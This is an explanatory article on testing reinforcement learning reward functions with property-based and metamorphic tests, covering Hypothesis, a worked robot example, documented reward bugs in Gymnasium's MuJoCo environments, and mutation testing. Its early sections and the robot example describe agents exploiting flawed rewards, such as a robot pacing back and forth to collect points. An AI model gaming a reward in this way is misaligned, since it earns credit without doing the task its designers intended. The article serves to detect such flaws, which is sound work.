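# Property-based and metamorphic testing of reinforcement learning reward functions

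## Reward functions as programs that can be tested

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The agent, which is the software that learns, observes the state of an environment such as a game or a simulated robot, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, together with the next state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training adjusts that rule so that the rewards add up to more. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use the common discounted form,

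```
return = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + …
```

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The reward function is the code that computes each r. It may score a state, a step from one state to the next, or a finished piece of work such as a language model's answer to a maths problem. Somebody has to write it, and it is often only a few lines long. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is 1 for every time step the pole stays up. In the Pac-Man games that Tappler and colleagues used, it is 10 for a pellet, 200 for a ghost, 500 for finishing the level, −500 for running into a dangerous ghost, and −1 per time step so that the agent hurries. LunarLander, where the agent sets a small spacecraft down on uneven ground, has something closer to a physics formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *MDPMORPH*, give it as follows,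 leaving out its sudden jumps:

```
reward     = shaping(next state) − shaping(state) − 0.3·(main engine + side engine)
shaping(s) = −100·( √(x² + y²) + √(vx² + vy²) + |θ| )
```

Here x and y are the lander's position, vx and vy its velocity, and θ its tilt. The reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slows down and tilts less, and falls when it uses fuel.

A mistake in a reward function is easy to make and hard to notice. Many bugs in ordinary programs cause a crash or an absurd result, but a reward function with a flipped sign still returns a plausible number. Training continues, and the agent gets good at whatever the code rewards. The resulting behaviour, which earns high reward without doing the intended task, is called an exploit.

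### Nobody knows the right number

Programmers normally catch bugs with unit tests. They pick an input, work out the right output by hand, and have the computer compare it with the program's output. This takes seconds for a sorting routine, but it is harder for a reward function. Suppose a lander is slightly left of its landing pad, tilted a little, and falling slowly, with its main engine at half power. The designer never had a number in mind for the correct reward here. She wanted a soft landing that doesn't waste fuel, and she first expressed that goal in numbers when she wrote the formula. She can calculate the reward from the formula by hand, but then the test will repeat any mistakes in the formula.

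Software-testing researchers call the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is right the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever makes that decision. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for test automation, because a human then has to judge the outputs. Reward functions are a recent addition to this literature. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives complicated numerical simulations and compilers as its examples. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) points out a consequence that also applies to reward code, which is that even when a strategy is good at choosing inputs that trigger a bug, testers may not recognize the failure unless the program crashes.

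A tester who doesn't know the correct reward value can instead check a weaker condition that any correct value must satisfy.

### Properties, generators and shrinking

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input of a program, written as executable code. Property-based testing means checking such a statement on many generated inputs. The style spread from Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, who described a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. One of their first examples concerns a function that reverses a list:

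```
reverse (xs ++ ys) == reverse ys ++ reverse xs
```

Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. This test works for any two lists and doesn't specify an expected output.

The programmer also needs a generator, the code that produces random inputs. QuickCheck comes with generators for common types such as integers and lists, and programmers write their own for the rest. QuickCheck then evaluates the property on 100 random inputs, a number that Claessen and Hughes call "rather arbitrary". It prints OK if the property holds every time, and otherwise prints the input that broke it. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately wrote the law with the lists in the wrong order on the right-hand side, the first random test failed, on the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

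Writing the generator can take more thought than writing the property. Claessen and Hughes show this with a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The property is that the list stays sorted, which only makes sense if it was sorted to begin with, so QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but most of the lists were trivial. In one run 43% were empty, and in another only 19 of the 100 had more than one element. Short lists passed the filter more often because every list of length zero or one is sorted, but only half the lists of length two are. An insert function that works only on very short lists could therefore have passed. Claessen and Hughes fixed this by writing a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

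Random inputs that trigger a failure tend to be large and messy, which makes the failure hard to diagnose. Most property-based testing tools therefore add shrinking, an automatic search for a simpler input that still fails. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how this works in Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python. A generator is in effect a function that turns a string of random bits into an input. Hypothesis saves this string, deletes parts of it or replaces them with smaller values, and reruns the generator on the result. It keeps each change that still triggers the failure. Because the generator produces every simplified input, each one obeys the rules the generator enforces. The search stops at a local minimum, so the result may not be the simplest failing input.

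MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds (2019) describe Hypothesis as a descendant of QuickCheck, and it kept QuickCheck's default of 100 examples. The Hypothesis documentation describes this default as a balance between running time and the chance of missing a bug, for tests that run repeatedly as a project changes. For a one-off test it recommends tens of thousands of examples, and it mentions that new bugs in SymPy, an algebra library, turned up only after several million. When an example fails, Hypothesis stops generating new ones, shrinks the failing example, and reruns the smallest failing case to check that the failure repeats. This rerun is useful for reward code with random noise, where the same input can pass on one run and fail on the next.

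Claessen and Hughes let the tester control the distribution of test inputs, whereas Hypothesis lets the tester specify which inputs are possible but not how likely each one is. Its maintainers argue in *Domain and distribution*, a page of the documentation, that people are bad at choosing distributions that find bugs because they tune for the bugs they already suspect. Hypothesis aims for neither uniform nor realistic inputs. When it draws integers from a range, for instance, it picks the two ends more often than uniform sampling would. This is sensible for most code, because programmers make many of their mistakes at boundaries. For a robot in a room, it means more tests at the walls.

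Fuzzing overlaps in practice with property-based testing. To fuzz a program is to run it on many random or mutated inputs to provoke wrong behaviour. The simplest sign of wrong behaviour is a crash, which needs no oracle, but faulty reward functions seldom crash. Fuzzing a reward function therefore also needs a property or some other way to judge the outputs, such as a second implementation to compare with. HypoFuzz, an add-on for Hypothesis, combines the two methods by monitoring how the code behaves during the run and shifting the inputs toward whatever triggers new behaviour.

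### Relations between two runs

Some of the most useful properties compare two runs of the same program. Segura and colleagues introduce the idea with the sine function. Suppose a program reports that sin(12) is −0.5365. Is that right? Few people could say. But every student of trigonometry learns that

```
sin(x) = sin(π − x)
```

so a tester can run the program on 12, run it again on π − 12, and compare. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without ever knowing the sine of 12. A rule of this kind, on how the output must change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way, is a metamorphic relation. The original input is the source test case and the transformed one is the follow-up.

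The relation can also be an inequality. Segura and colleagues describe a test of Google's search engine in which adding a word to a query should not increase the number of results. "Metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so that pair passed. Simple relations can be effective. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a single simple relation exposed over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers.

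Passing a metamorphic test proves little, though. Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property, one that follows logically from what the program should compute. Many wrong programs satisfy it too. A sine routine that always returned zero would pass the test above, and so would one that returned twice the true value. Testers therefore use several relations together, chosen so that one may catch a bug that another misses.

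### A robot in a room

For example, suppose a robot moves around a square room, 10 metres by 10. In one time step it moves at most a metre, from position p to position q, using motor effort u between 0 and 1. The goal is at g. The designer wants the robot to get there without wasting energy, so the reward is the progress toward the goal in metres, plus 10 for arriving within half a metre of it, minus a small penalty for effort. The attempt ends when the robot arrives.

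```
def reward(p, u, q, g):
    progress = dist(p, g) - dist(q, g)
    bonus = 10 if dist(q, g) <= 0.5 else 0
    return progress + bonus - 0.1 * u
```

Nobody needs to know the right reward for any particular step in order to write down five things that must be true of all of them. With r for the reward function:

```
bounds        −1.1 ≤ r(p, u, q, g) ≤ 11
mirror        r(Mp, u, Mq, Mg) = r(p, u, q, g),  where M(x, y) = (10 − x, y)
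translation   r(p+t, u, q+t, g+t) = r(p, u, q, g),  if every shifted point stays in the room
progress      if dist(q1, g) < dist(q2, g), then r(p, u, q1, g) > r(p, u, q2, g)
bonus         r(p, u, q, g) > 5 exactly when dist(q, g) ≤ 0.5
```

The bounds hold because a robot that moves at most a metre can get at most a metre closer or farther, the bonus is 0 or 10, and the effort penalty is between 0 and 0.1. Passing distances in centimetres would violate them almost at once. The mirror check flips the room left to right and expects the same reward. It catches a "distance" computed by adding coordinate differences without accounting for their signs. The translation check slides the robot and the goal across the floor together. If a goal from an earlier version were still hard-coded at the centre of the room, the mirror check would pass, because the flip leaves the centre in place, but the translation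 check would fail. The progress check holds the start, the effort and the goal fixed and compares two possible end positions. The bonus check uses a threshold of 5 because the reward is at most 1 without the bonus and at least 9.4 with it. The lower limit is 9.4 because a step that ends within half a metre of the goal cannot have lost more than half a metre of progress.

Now plant a bug. A programmer thinks of progress as a distance, remembers that distances are never negative, and wraps the term in an absolute value:

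```
    progress = abs(dist(p, g) - dist(q, g))
```

The code still runs and still returns sensible-looking numbers. Four of the five checks pass. The reward stays within bounds, the mirrored and shifted rooms still give equal rewards, and the bonus still appears only at the goal. The progress check fails. Written for Hypothesis, on a grid of whole metres, it looks like this:

```
coord = st.integers(0, 10)
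point = st.tuples(coord, coord)
step  = st.sampled_from([(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, -1), (-1, 0)])

@given(g=point, p=point, u=st.floats(0, 1), s1=step, s2=step)
def test_more_progress_pays_more(g, p, u, s1, s2):
    q1, q2 = add(p, s1), add(p, s2)
    assume(in_room(q1) and in_room(q2))
    assume(dist(q1, g) < dist(q2, g))
    assert reward(p, u, q1, g) > reward(p, u, q2, g)
```

The two `assume` lines discard draws that leave the room or that don't put q1 nearer the goal. About six in ten of the remaining draws fail, so the test finds the bug within the first few tries. The first failure might have the goal at (7, 2), the robot at (3, 9), and an effort of 0.637. A step left would then be worth 0.48 and a step up 0.82, even though the step up ends farther from the goal. This counterexample is valid but tedious to read.

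Shrinking makes it legible. Integers shrink toward zero, and a choice from a list shrinks toward the first item, which here is standing still. Take the draws in the order in which the test lists them, starting with the goal. A goal and a robot both at (0, 0) cause no failure, because standing still there earns the bonus and beats any step away. Put the robot one metre up, and the smallest failing case appears:

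```
g = (0, 0)    p = (0, 1)    u = 0
stand still       q1 = (0, 1)    reward |1 − 1| = 0
step away         q2 = (0, 2)    reward |1 − 2| = 1
```

The robot earns a full point for walking away from the goal, so anyone who reads those lines will check the absolute value next. If the test drew the robot first and the goal second, the same procedure would end on a sideways step worth 0.41, which shows the fault a little less clearly. The effect on training would be large. Without discounting, a robot that starts five metres from the goal and walks straight to it earns about 15 in total, while a robot that paces one metre back and forth for a hundred steps earns at least 90.

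The checks can still miss errors in this example. If the designer meant to give the progress term full weight but typed `0.5 *` in front of it, all five would still pass, because the reward would still be within bounds, symmetric, increasing with progress, and have its bonus in the right place. None of the five properties specifies how much a metre of progress should count against a unit of effort. That depends on what the designer wants, which relations between runs cannot determine. The choice of grid also hides errors. If the code gave the bonus within 0.9 metres of the goal instead of 0.5, the tests would still pass, because every point on a whole-metre grid is either on the goal or at least a metre from it.

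Drawing positions from the real numbers would close that gap but could cause false alarms. Computers round real numbers, so sliding the whole room by 0.1 metres can change the reward in its last decimal place, and the translation check then fails although the code is right. Claessen and Hughes warned of the cause in 2000, noting that addition is associative for Haskell's integers but not for its floating-point numbers. The usual remedy is to accept any difference smaller than, say, a billionth. A false alarm can also occur when a designer changes what the reward is meant to do. If she adds a penalty for bumping into walls, sliding the robot up against a wall should change the reward, so the translation check needs correcting.

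### The reward, the simulator and the policy

The mirror relation applies in a different form to each of the three pieces of software in the room example. The reward function scores a step. The simulator takes a position and a motor command and returns the next position. The trained policy takes the positions of the robot and the goal and returns a command.

```
reward      reward(Mp, u, Mq, Mg) = reward(p, u, q, g)
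simulator   simulate(Mp, mirrored command) = M simulate(p, command)
policy      policy(Mp, Mg) = mirrored policy(p, g)
```

If the reward relation fails, training optimizes the wrong objective. If the simulator relation fails, the robot may learn to rely on physics that doesn't exist. If the policy relation fails, it often means only that the robot saw more of one side of the room during training, and the reward code may be correct.

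Most published metamorphic testing in reinforcement learning concerns the policy. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) fuzz a policy with pairs of situations, one easier than the other by construction, and count it as a bug when the policy succeeds in the harder one but fails in the easier one. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) introduce NOMOS, a small language for writing such relations. One of their examples lowers the ground in LunarLander, which gives the lander more time, and requires it to win at least as many of ten games as before. Li and colleagues' tool, MDPMORPH, applies nine general relations to trained agents in CartPole, LunarLander and a walking-robot task. On average, each relation detected 84% of the faults the researchers planted in the agents' neural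 networks.

These tools work as intended, but they provide little information about reward code. Even the MDPMORPH relation that compares rewards directly assumes the reward function is correct. It checks that two identical starts lead to nearly the same reward sequence, and every planted fault is in the network. The robot that learned from the absolute-value bug might pass all such tests, because it could pace just as steadily in the mirrored room, from slightly different starting points, and on every repetition.

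Testing a policy also takes longer. Checking the relations in MDPMORPH requires running whole games, and checking all nine took Li and colleagues about 2 minutes per test suite for CartPole, 7 hours for LunarLander and 9 hours for the walker. They also fitted the tolerances in those relations to an agent they assumed was correct, so the tolerances are only useful for checking later versions of that agent. The five checks on the room need no trained agent or simulator, and a hundred calls to a three-line function take a fraction of a second.

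## Reward bugs in the standard robot simulators

The bug in the room example was artificial, but real ones remained for years in some of the most widely used robot simulations in reinforcement learning. These simulations are part of Gymnasium, a Python library that gives learning algorithms a common interface to many environments. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) report that the library has been downloaded over 18 million times. The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains the library, which grew out of OpenAI's older Gym.

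The robot environments run on MuJoCo, a physics engine. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d has two legs, Ant has four, and Humanoid adds arms. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward for one time step as

```
reward = healthy bonus + forward speed − control cost − contact cost
```

The healthy bonus adds a fixed amount, 1 for Ant and 5 for Humanoid, for every step the robot hasn't fallen over. The control cost penalizes large motor torques, and the contact cost penalizes hard contact with the floor. Hopper and Walker2d use the same formula without the contact cost.

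Each environment has a version number, as in Ant-v4, so researchers can tell whether two papers used the same version. The Farama Foundation dates the first versions to 2016 and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these environments. It announced version 5 on 4 October 2024 and listed the errors it corrected. The table also includes a maze from the related library Gymnasium-Robotics.

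| Bug | Environments affected | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus paid to a fallen robot | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid before v5 | A positive bonus implies a healthy robot |
| Contact cost always zero | Humanoid-v4; Ant and Humanoid v2 and v3 with MuJoCo 2.0 or later | A term with a non-zero weight varies |
| Reported control cost mislabelled or unweighted | Ant and Reacher before v5 | The reported terms add up to the reward |
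| Different friction on the two feet | Walker2d v2, v3 and v4 | Swapping the legs leaves the reward unchanged |
| No reward for reaching the goal | AntMaze v3 in continuing mode | Arriving at the goal pays |

None of these tests needs a trained agent. The mechanism of each bug also gives a rough estimate, not a measurement, of how many random steps its test needs.

### A bonus for falling over

According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the hopper counts as unhealthy when its torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. By default, the episode then ends. Before version 5, the code added the bonus for being healthy on every step, even when the hopper was unhealthy. With the default setting, this error affected only the last step of an episode, and didn't occur if the hopper stayed healthy until the 1,000-step limit.

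The code contradicted a rule that users could read. The older documentation for versions 3 and 4 promised the bonus only if the robot is healthy after the time step. Farama dates version 3 to 2018, so the mismatch lasted about six years. As a property, the rule is

```
bonus > 0   implies   height > 0.7 and −0.2 < tilt < 0.2
```

Hopper didn't report its bonus separately before version 5, so a tester would have had to recover it by subtracting the forward speed from the total reward and adding back the control cost.

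A single random episode ought to expose the bug. The hopper starts almost upright, with a random tilt of at most 0.005 radians. From a typical start, a rigid pole 1.25 metres tall, the hopper's starting height, would take about a second and a half to lean 0.2 radians, or just under 200 steps of 0.008 seconds. A jointed leg with random torques on its motors should fall sooner. How the tester sets up the generator matters more than the number of examples. If each of Hypothesis's default 100 examples were a single step from the starting position, the robot would still be upright in all of them and the test would pass. A generator that draws the robot's height and tilt directly would find a failure within a few draws.

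Farama's announcement states that the fix speeds up learning but gives no figure. The extra reward looks tiny, at one point per fall for Hopper, where a good policy earns 3,800, and five per fall for Humanoid. It matters most early in training, when every episode is short and ends in a fall, because it is then a noticeable share of the return and the agent gets it on the step that should have taught it not to fall.

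### A cost that stayed at zero

In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, GitHub user pratikac (2019) posted a short loop that sent random actions to the ant and printed part of its observation. The last 84 of the 111 numbers, which hold the contact forces, were zero on every step, even though an ant standing on the floor should register some force. Another user traced the zeros to a change listed in MuJoCo's changelog. From version 2.0 on, the engine computed these forces only when a model or program requested them. The reward subtracts a weighted sum of the squares of these forces, so this penalty was also zero.

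Developers chose to require the older MuJoCo, but a GitHub user still reported zeros with MuJoCo 2.1 in February 2022. Ant-v4 no longer had the fault, but the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists a bug in Humanoid-v4 that makes the contact cost always 0. Version 5 restored the cost more than five years after pratikac's report.

The property that fails here concerns a whole run instead of a single step:

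```
weight > 0   implies   contact cost > 0 on at least one step of the run
```

The run has to be long enough for the robot to touch something. The ant's torso starts 0.75 metres up, and an object dropped from that height reaches the floor in 0.39 seconds, or eight of the ant's time steps. The humanoid starts at 1.4 metres with shorter time steps and would need at most 36. The feet of both robots touch down earlier, so a hundred time steps of random actions should be enough for either.

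The missing term in Ant would have been hard to notice from scores. According to the documentation, version 5 clips each of its 78 contact forces to between −1 and 1 and uses a weight of 0.0005, so the penalty can never exceed 0.039 per step, while the healthy bonus is 1. But the zeroed forces also removed information from the agent's observations, and they made results hard to compare because Ant-v3 had slightly different reward functions under MuJoCo 1.5 and 2.0.

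Users in pratikac's thread discussed how much this mattered. One argued that comparing methods within a single setup remained as valid as any other comparison. Another agreed but worried that method X might beat its rivals under the old engine, then lose to method Y in a later paper that used the new one, even though X would still have won under the old engine. Both are right, so the problem affects papers that copy a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method.

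### Terms that don't add up

Many environments return the separate reward terms in a dictionary called `info`, alongside the reward. Farama's list of fixes for Ant includes a bug in which the control cost entry in `info` sometimes held the contact cost instead. This presumably happened when users switched on `use_contact_forces`, because Ant-v4 included the contact cost only then. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target, the control cost reported in `info` left out its weight.

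The property is a sum:

```
reward = sum of the terms reported in info     (up to rounding error)
```

One random step should be enough to make the check fail for Ant. The control cost is half the sum of the eight squared torques and averages about 1.3 when the torques are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. That is far more than the contact cost that replaced it. The check would pass only if the ant's motors were off. For Reacher, the check fails whenever the weight differs from 1.

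The agent trains on the total, which was right, so these errors shouldn't affect learning, and the maintainers don't claim that they did. But a researcher who plots the terms to find out why a robot moves badly, or who retunes the weights from those plots, works from wrong numbers. The check also depends on the environment reporting every term, which Hopper and Walker2d began to do only in version 5. Checking the sum is now one of the easiest tests to add.

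### Right formula, wrong moment

In Pusher, a robot arm moves an object to a goal. Before version 5, the distance terms in its reward came from the state before the physics step, while the observation came from the state after it. Version 5 uses the later state for both. A test can catch this kind of error by recomputing the reward from the returned observation and comparing it with the returned reward. The test should fail on the first step in which the arm moves, provided the tolerance is smaller than the distance the fingertip covers in one step.

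AntMaze had a more serious error of the same kind. The ant walks through a maze and, in the default "sparse" version, earns 1 when it is at the goal and 0 otherwise. In continuing mode, the environment picks a new goal when the ant arrives instead of ending the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics explain that the code moved the goal before computing the reward. It therefore measured the ant's distance to the new goal, and the reward was zero for the whole episode even when the ant reached the goal.

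The bug affected all the version 3 mazes when users ran them in continuing mode. Farama released these mazes on 9 January 2023 and fixed the order of operations on 18 September. The notes don't cover the effect on learning, but with the sparse reward every policy had a return of zero, so there was nothing to learn from. The maze also offers a "dense" reward, the negative distance to the goal. With that reward, the same order of operations would have penalized the agent on the step it reached a goal, by the distance to the next goal.

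```
dist(ant after the step, goal before the step) < 0.45   implies   reward = 1
```

The threshold is 0.45 metres because the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page gives the goal radius as 0.5 in one place and 0.45 in another, and any point within 0.45 metres of the goal is inside both radii.

Random actions are nearly useless for this test. An ant with random torques mostly twitches in place, and the goal is around a corner, so it might not arrive once in millions of steps. The property would hold on every step without ever applying, just as the insert function passed because nearly all its test lists were trivial. The contact-cost check, which requires a term to vary, would not help either. It would report a failure for both the broken maze and the corrected one, because an ant that never arrives earns zero in both. The tester has to build the rare case by hand by resetting the maze, overwriting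 the goal with the ant's own position, and taking one step.

The test must call `step`, because the function that computes the reward from two positions was correct all along, and a test that called it directly would pass. The bug was in another function, which decided whether the episode was over and, in continuing mode, also moved the goal. Version 4 split this into one function that only checks whether the episode is over and another that only updates the goal.

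An existing rule might have caught the bug. The library's introduction, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, states that the reward from `step` must always equal the reward recomputed from the achieved and desired goals in the returned observation. When an ant has just reached its goal, this check catches the bug if the observation still contains the old goal. If the observation already contains the new goal, both rewards are zero and the check passes despite the bug. A test that uses the goal saved from before the step does not depend on which goal the observation contains.

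Properties copied from documentation can also be wrong. The September release added a `reset_target` option for continuing mode. According to the release notes, setting it to true moves the goal to a new place when the agent reaches it, but according to the Ant Maze page, it keeps the goal where it is. A test based on either description has an even chance of raising a false alarm.

### A walker with two different feet

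The Walker2d robot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right from version 2, which the Farama Foundation dates to 2018, until version 5 set both to 1.9. Farama's *Walker2D* page explains that the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move. It doesn't report how this changed learning.

No test of the reward function alone can find this bug, because the reward function is correct. It uses the torso's forward movement, the sum of the squared torques, and whether the robot is healthy. Swapping the two legs changes none of these. The friction numbers are in the file that describes the robot's body, and they influence the reward only by changing where the body ends up. Somebody who thought to compare the two numbers in the file would have seen the difference at once. A test that doesn't know where to look has to run the simulator. The relation is the mirror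 check from the room, except that the walker lives in a flat, two-dimensional world, so its mirror image is the same robot with its legs exchanged:

```
S           exchange the right leg's angles, velocities and torques with the left leg's
simulator   simulate(S state, S action) = S simulate(state, action)
reward      both steps earn the same reward
```

Friction limits a foot only when it pushes sideways against the floor, so states with the feet in the air are no use for this test. Random torques from the standing start should produce sideways pushes within a few dozen steps. Comparing single steps from states collected along a random run is safer than comparing two long runs, because small rounding differences can grow quickly when feet strike the floor, and the long runs could diverge even with a perfectly symmetric robot.

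Pusher had a comparable fault in its model, where the object that the arm pushes was less dense than air until version 5. A simulator upgrade can also break a task whose reward code is unchanged. Users on GitHub later reported that Pusher's collisions stopped working with MuJoCo 3.0, apparently because of the environment's model. If the arm can't move the object, the reward for bringing it closer to the goal stays constant, and a test that requires this term to vary would fail. Random arm movements may seldom reach the object, however, so the generator should start the arm next to it.

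### What the ready-made checks cover

Gymnasium inherited an environment checker from Gym that runs automatically when a program creates an environment. Since the version described in the Farama Foundation's *v0.24.1 Release Notes*, the checker has been a wrapper that inspects only what the first reset and first step return. It checks that the reward is a number and is neither undefined nor infinite. All five bugs in the table pass this check. The checker is useful for catching rewards that are text or the result of a division by zero, and its designers evidently wanted it to add almost no computation. But one step from the starting position is unlikely to reveal bugs that appear when a robot falls or reaches its target.

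MO-Gymnasium, a related library for tasks with several objectives, goes a little further. Its environments return a list of rewards, one per objective, and declare the lowest and highest value that each can take. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0, from June 2023, record corrections to these ranges and new tests that rewards stay inside them. How much such a test can find depends on the declared range. For Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* it runs from minus infinity to infinity, so no reward can fall outside it. For Farama Foundation's *MO-Reacher* it runs from −1 to 1, and the formula is

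```
reward = 1 − 4·(distance from fingertip to target)²
```

This falls below −1 once the distance exceeds 0.71 metres, so the test can fail, for example on the centimetre mistake from the room. But a bounds test wouldn't have caught any of the five bugs in the table, because a wrong bonus of 1, a cost of 0 and a maze reward of 0 are all ordinary values.

The maintainers also use differential testing, running two implementations on the same inputs and inspecting any disagreements. Qodo, a company that sells testing tools, reproduces one of Gym's tests, which sends the same 1,000 actions to an old and a new version of an environment and requires matching observations and rewards. MO-Gymnasium added a similar comparison with Gymnasium in October 2024. For Hopper, the sum of its three rewards, weighted by 1, 0 and 0.001, should equal the Gymnasium reward. These tests are good at finding accidental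 changes, but they can't find a mistake that both versions share, such as the walker's unequal feet, which survived three versions in a row.

### Correct code for a doubtful objective

Some oddities in these rewards are not bugs. Ant's stated goal is to move forward, yet an ant that lies still with its motors off collects nearly 1 point per step, or about 1,000 in a full episode. Running all eight motors at half power costs 1 point per step, so an ant doing this must move faster than 1 metre per second to earn more than one that lies still. The per-step bonus matters even more in Humanoid. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, compared with at most 3,750 for one that runs at 2 metres per second and falls after 500 steps.

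The code computes these numbers exactly as the documentation describes, and all the properties in the table hold for a standing ant. Whether the bonus is too large depends on what the designer wants, and somebody building a robot that mustn't fall might consider it too small. A bug is a difference between the code and the written rule, and a property taken from that rule can find it. When the rule expresses the goal poorly, a test also needs a statement of which behaviour should earn more.

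One decision about Ant falls between the two categories. The maintainers turned contact forces off by default in version 4, in both the observation and the reward, because agents seemed to learn better without them. A contributor then noticed that only one of the two sets of runs had included the contact cost in its reward, so their returns weren't comparable. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* records the December 2022 exchange, in which a maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong and apologized. Ant-v4 did what its code was meant to do, but a check that a weighted term must vary would still have failed, and the failure would have given somebody a useful reason to question the change.

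Correcting a reward function also makes earlier scores harder to interpret. Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, changed its reward functions between versions. *Meta-World+* (2025) reran several learning algorithms on the past reward functions and found that results from different versions were inconsistent. Farama avoids this problem by leaving released versions unchanged. When the Pusher collisions failed, a maintainer argued against repairing version 5 because researchers might already be using its early release. He suggested blocking Pusher on MuJoCo 3.0 and later, and leaving the repair for a possible version 6.

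## A QuickCheck-style test suite measured on planted bugs

Every simulator test above was written for a bug that somebody had already found, which makes a test easy to write. A fairer measure of a test suite is how many bugs it catches that its author didn't know about. Mutation testing estimates this by planting small artificial bugs in a program, one at a time, and running the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

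The robot in the room makes a convenient subject. Here are the last two lines of its reward function and three possible mutants:

```
original    bonus = 10 if dist(q, g) <= 0.5 else 0
            return progress + bonus - 0.1 * u

mutant A    <= 0.5       becomes   > 0.5
mutant B    <= 0.5       becomes   < 0.5
mutant C    - 0.1 * u    becomes   + 0.1 * u
```

The bonus check kills mutant A almost immediately because A gives the bonus everywhere except at the goal. Mutant B survives because it differs from the original only when the robot stops exactly half a metre from the goal. That can't happen on a whole-metre grid, and it would make little difference if it did.

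Mutant C pays the robot for wasting energy. Of the five checks, only the bounds can catch it, and only when the robot moves a metre and lands on the goal, which pushes the reward slightly above the limit of 11. If the test draws positions evenly from the grid, this happens about once in 150 draws, so a run of 100 examples misses the bug about half the time. The mutant points to a missing property, which would fail on nearly every draw:

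```
effort    if u1 < u2, then r(p, u1, q, g) ≥ r(p, u2, q, g)
```

Somebody has to look at each survivor to decide whether it is like B, which nobody needs to kill, or like C.

### A reinforcement learning problem in eight parts

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) uses mutation testing to evaluate *Symsim*, their Scala library of QuickCheck-style tests. To their knowledge, it was the first property-based test suite for reinforcement learning. Ghaffari's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reprints the paper.

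They define a reinforcement learning problem as eight parts: the environment's states, a distribution over starting states, the actions, a smaller set of states that the agent can observe, a function that maps the environment's states to the observable ones, a transition function, a reward function, and a test for whether an episode is over. Their running example is a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle at position 10. Its position runs from 0 to 15 and its speed from 0 to 10. The agent sees both rounded down to a multiple of five, which leaves 12 observable states, and chooses among seven braking strengths from −10 to −0.001. The reward depends on the state the car reaches and the braking strength a:

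```
reward(s, a) = −100 if the position in s is at least 10, otherwise a
```

Some properties apply to any problem written in this form. Every state must map to a valid observable state, including starting states and the states reached after any step. No starting state may already be final. If the problem is supposed to end, random actions must end it within a time limit. After a number of updates, every entry in the learning algorithm's table of estimated returns must still be an ordinary floating-point number. Only this last property involves the reward, and it detects only rewards large enough to make the estimates overflow.

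The other properties belong to a single problem. Three for the car concern physics: its position never becomes negative, braking never moves a stopped car, and braking never sends a moving car backward. Varshosaz and colleagues had made all three mistakes in their first model of the car. Two more concern the reward, with p for position and v for speed:

```
distance    if p1 ≤ p2 and v1 = v2, then reward(s1, a) ≥ reward(s2, a)
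speed       if p1 = p2 and v1 ≤ v2, then reward(s1, a) ≥ reward(s2, a)
```

A car farther from the obstacle should earn at least as much reward as a nearer one at the same speed, and a slower car at least as much as a faster one in the same place. These rules are sensible but weak. A reward function that always returned zero would satisfy both. So would one that rewarded hard braking because the sign of its braking penalty was flipped, since each rule compares two states under the same action. The car needs the same kind of effort check as the robot. In any given state, gentler braking should earn at least as much reward as harder braking.

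The generator can weaken these rules further. The car's default generator draws position and speed from zero up to the largest floating-point value, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If it draws uniformly, practically every car is already past the obstacle, and a reward test would compare −100 with −100. To test that a braking car never moves backward, Varshosaz and colleagues replaced this generator with one that draws from 0 to 10.

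The car's reward also has a weakness that only appears over a whole episode. Its designers wanted to discourage abrupt braking, and the reward does so within any single step. But each step changes the speed by a times the length of the time step, so before discounting, the penalties for stopping from a given speed add up to the same total, apart from any excess braking in the last step. With time steps of 1, the total penalty for stopping from speed 5 is 5 whether the car brakes once at −5 or twice at −2.5. Discounting shrinks later penalties, which favours delaying the braking. With γ = 0.9, the total is 4.75 for two steps at −2.5, but about 4.5 for coasting for one step and then braking at −5. None of the car's properties compares the returns of two complete stops, so none of them can detect this weakness.

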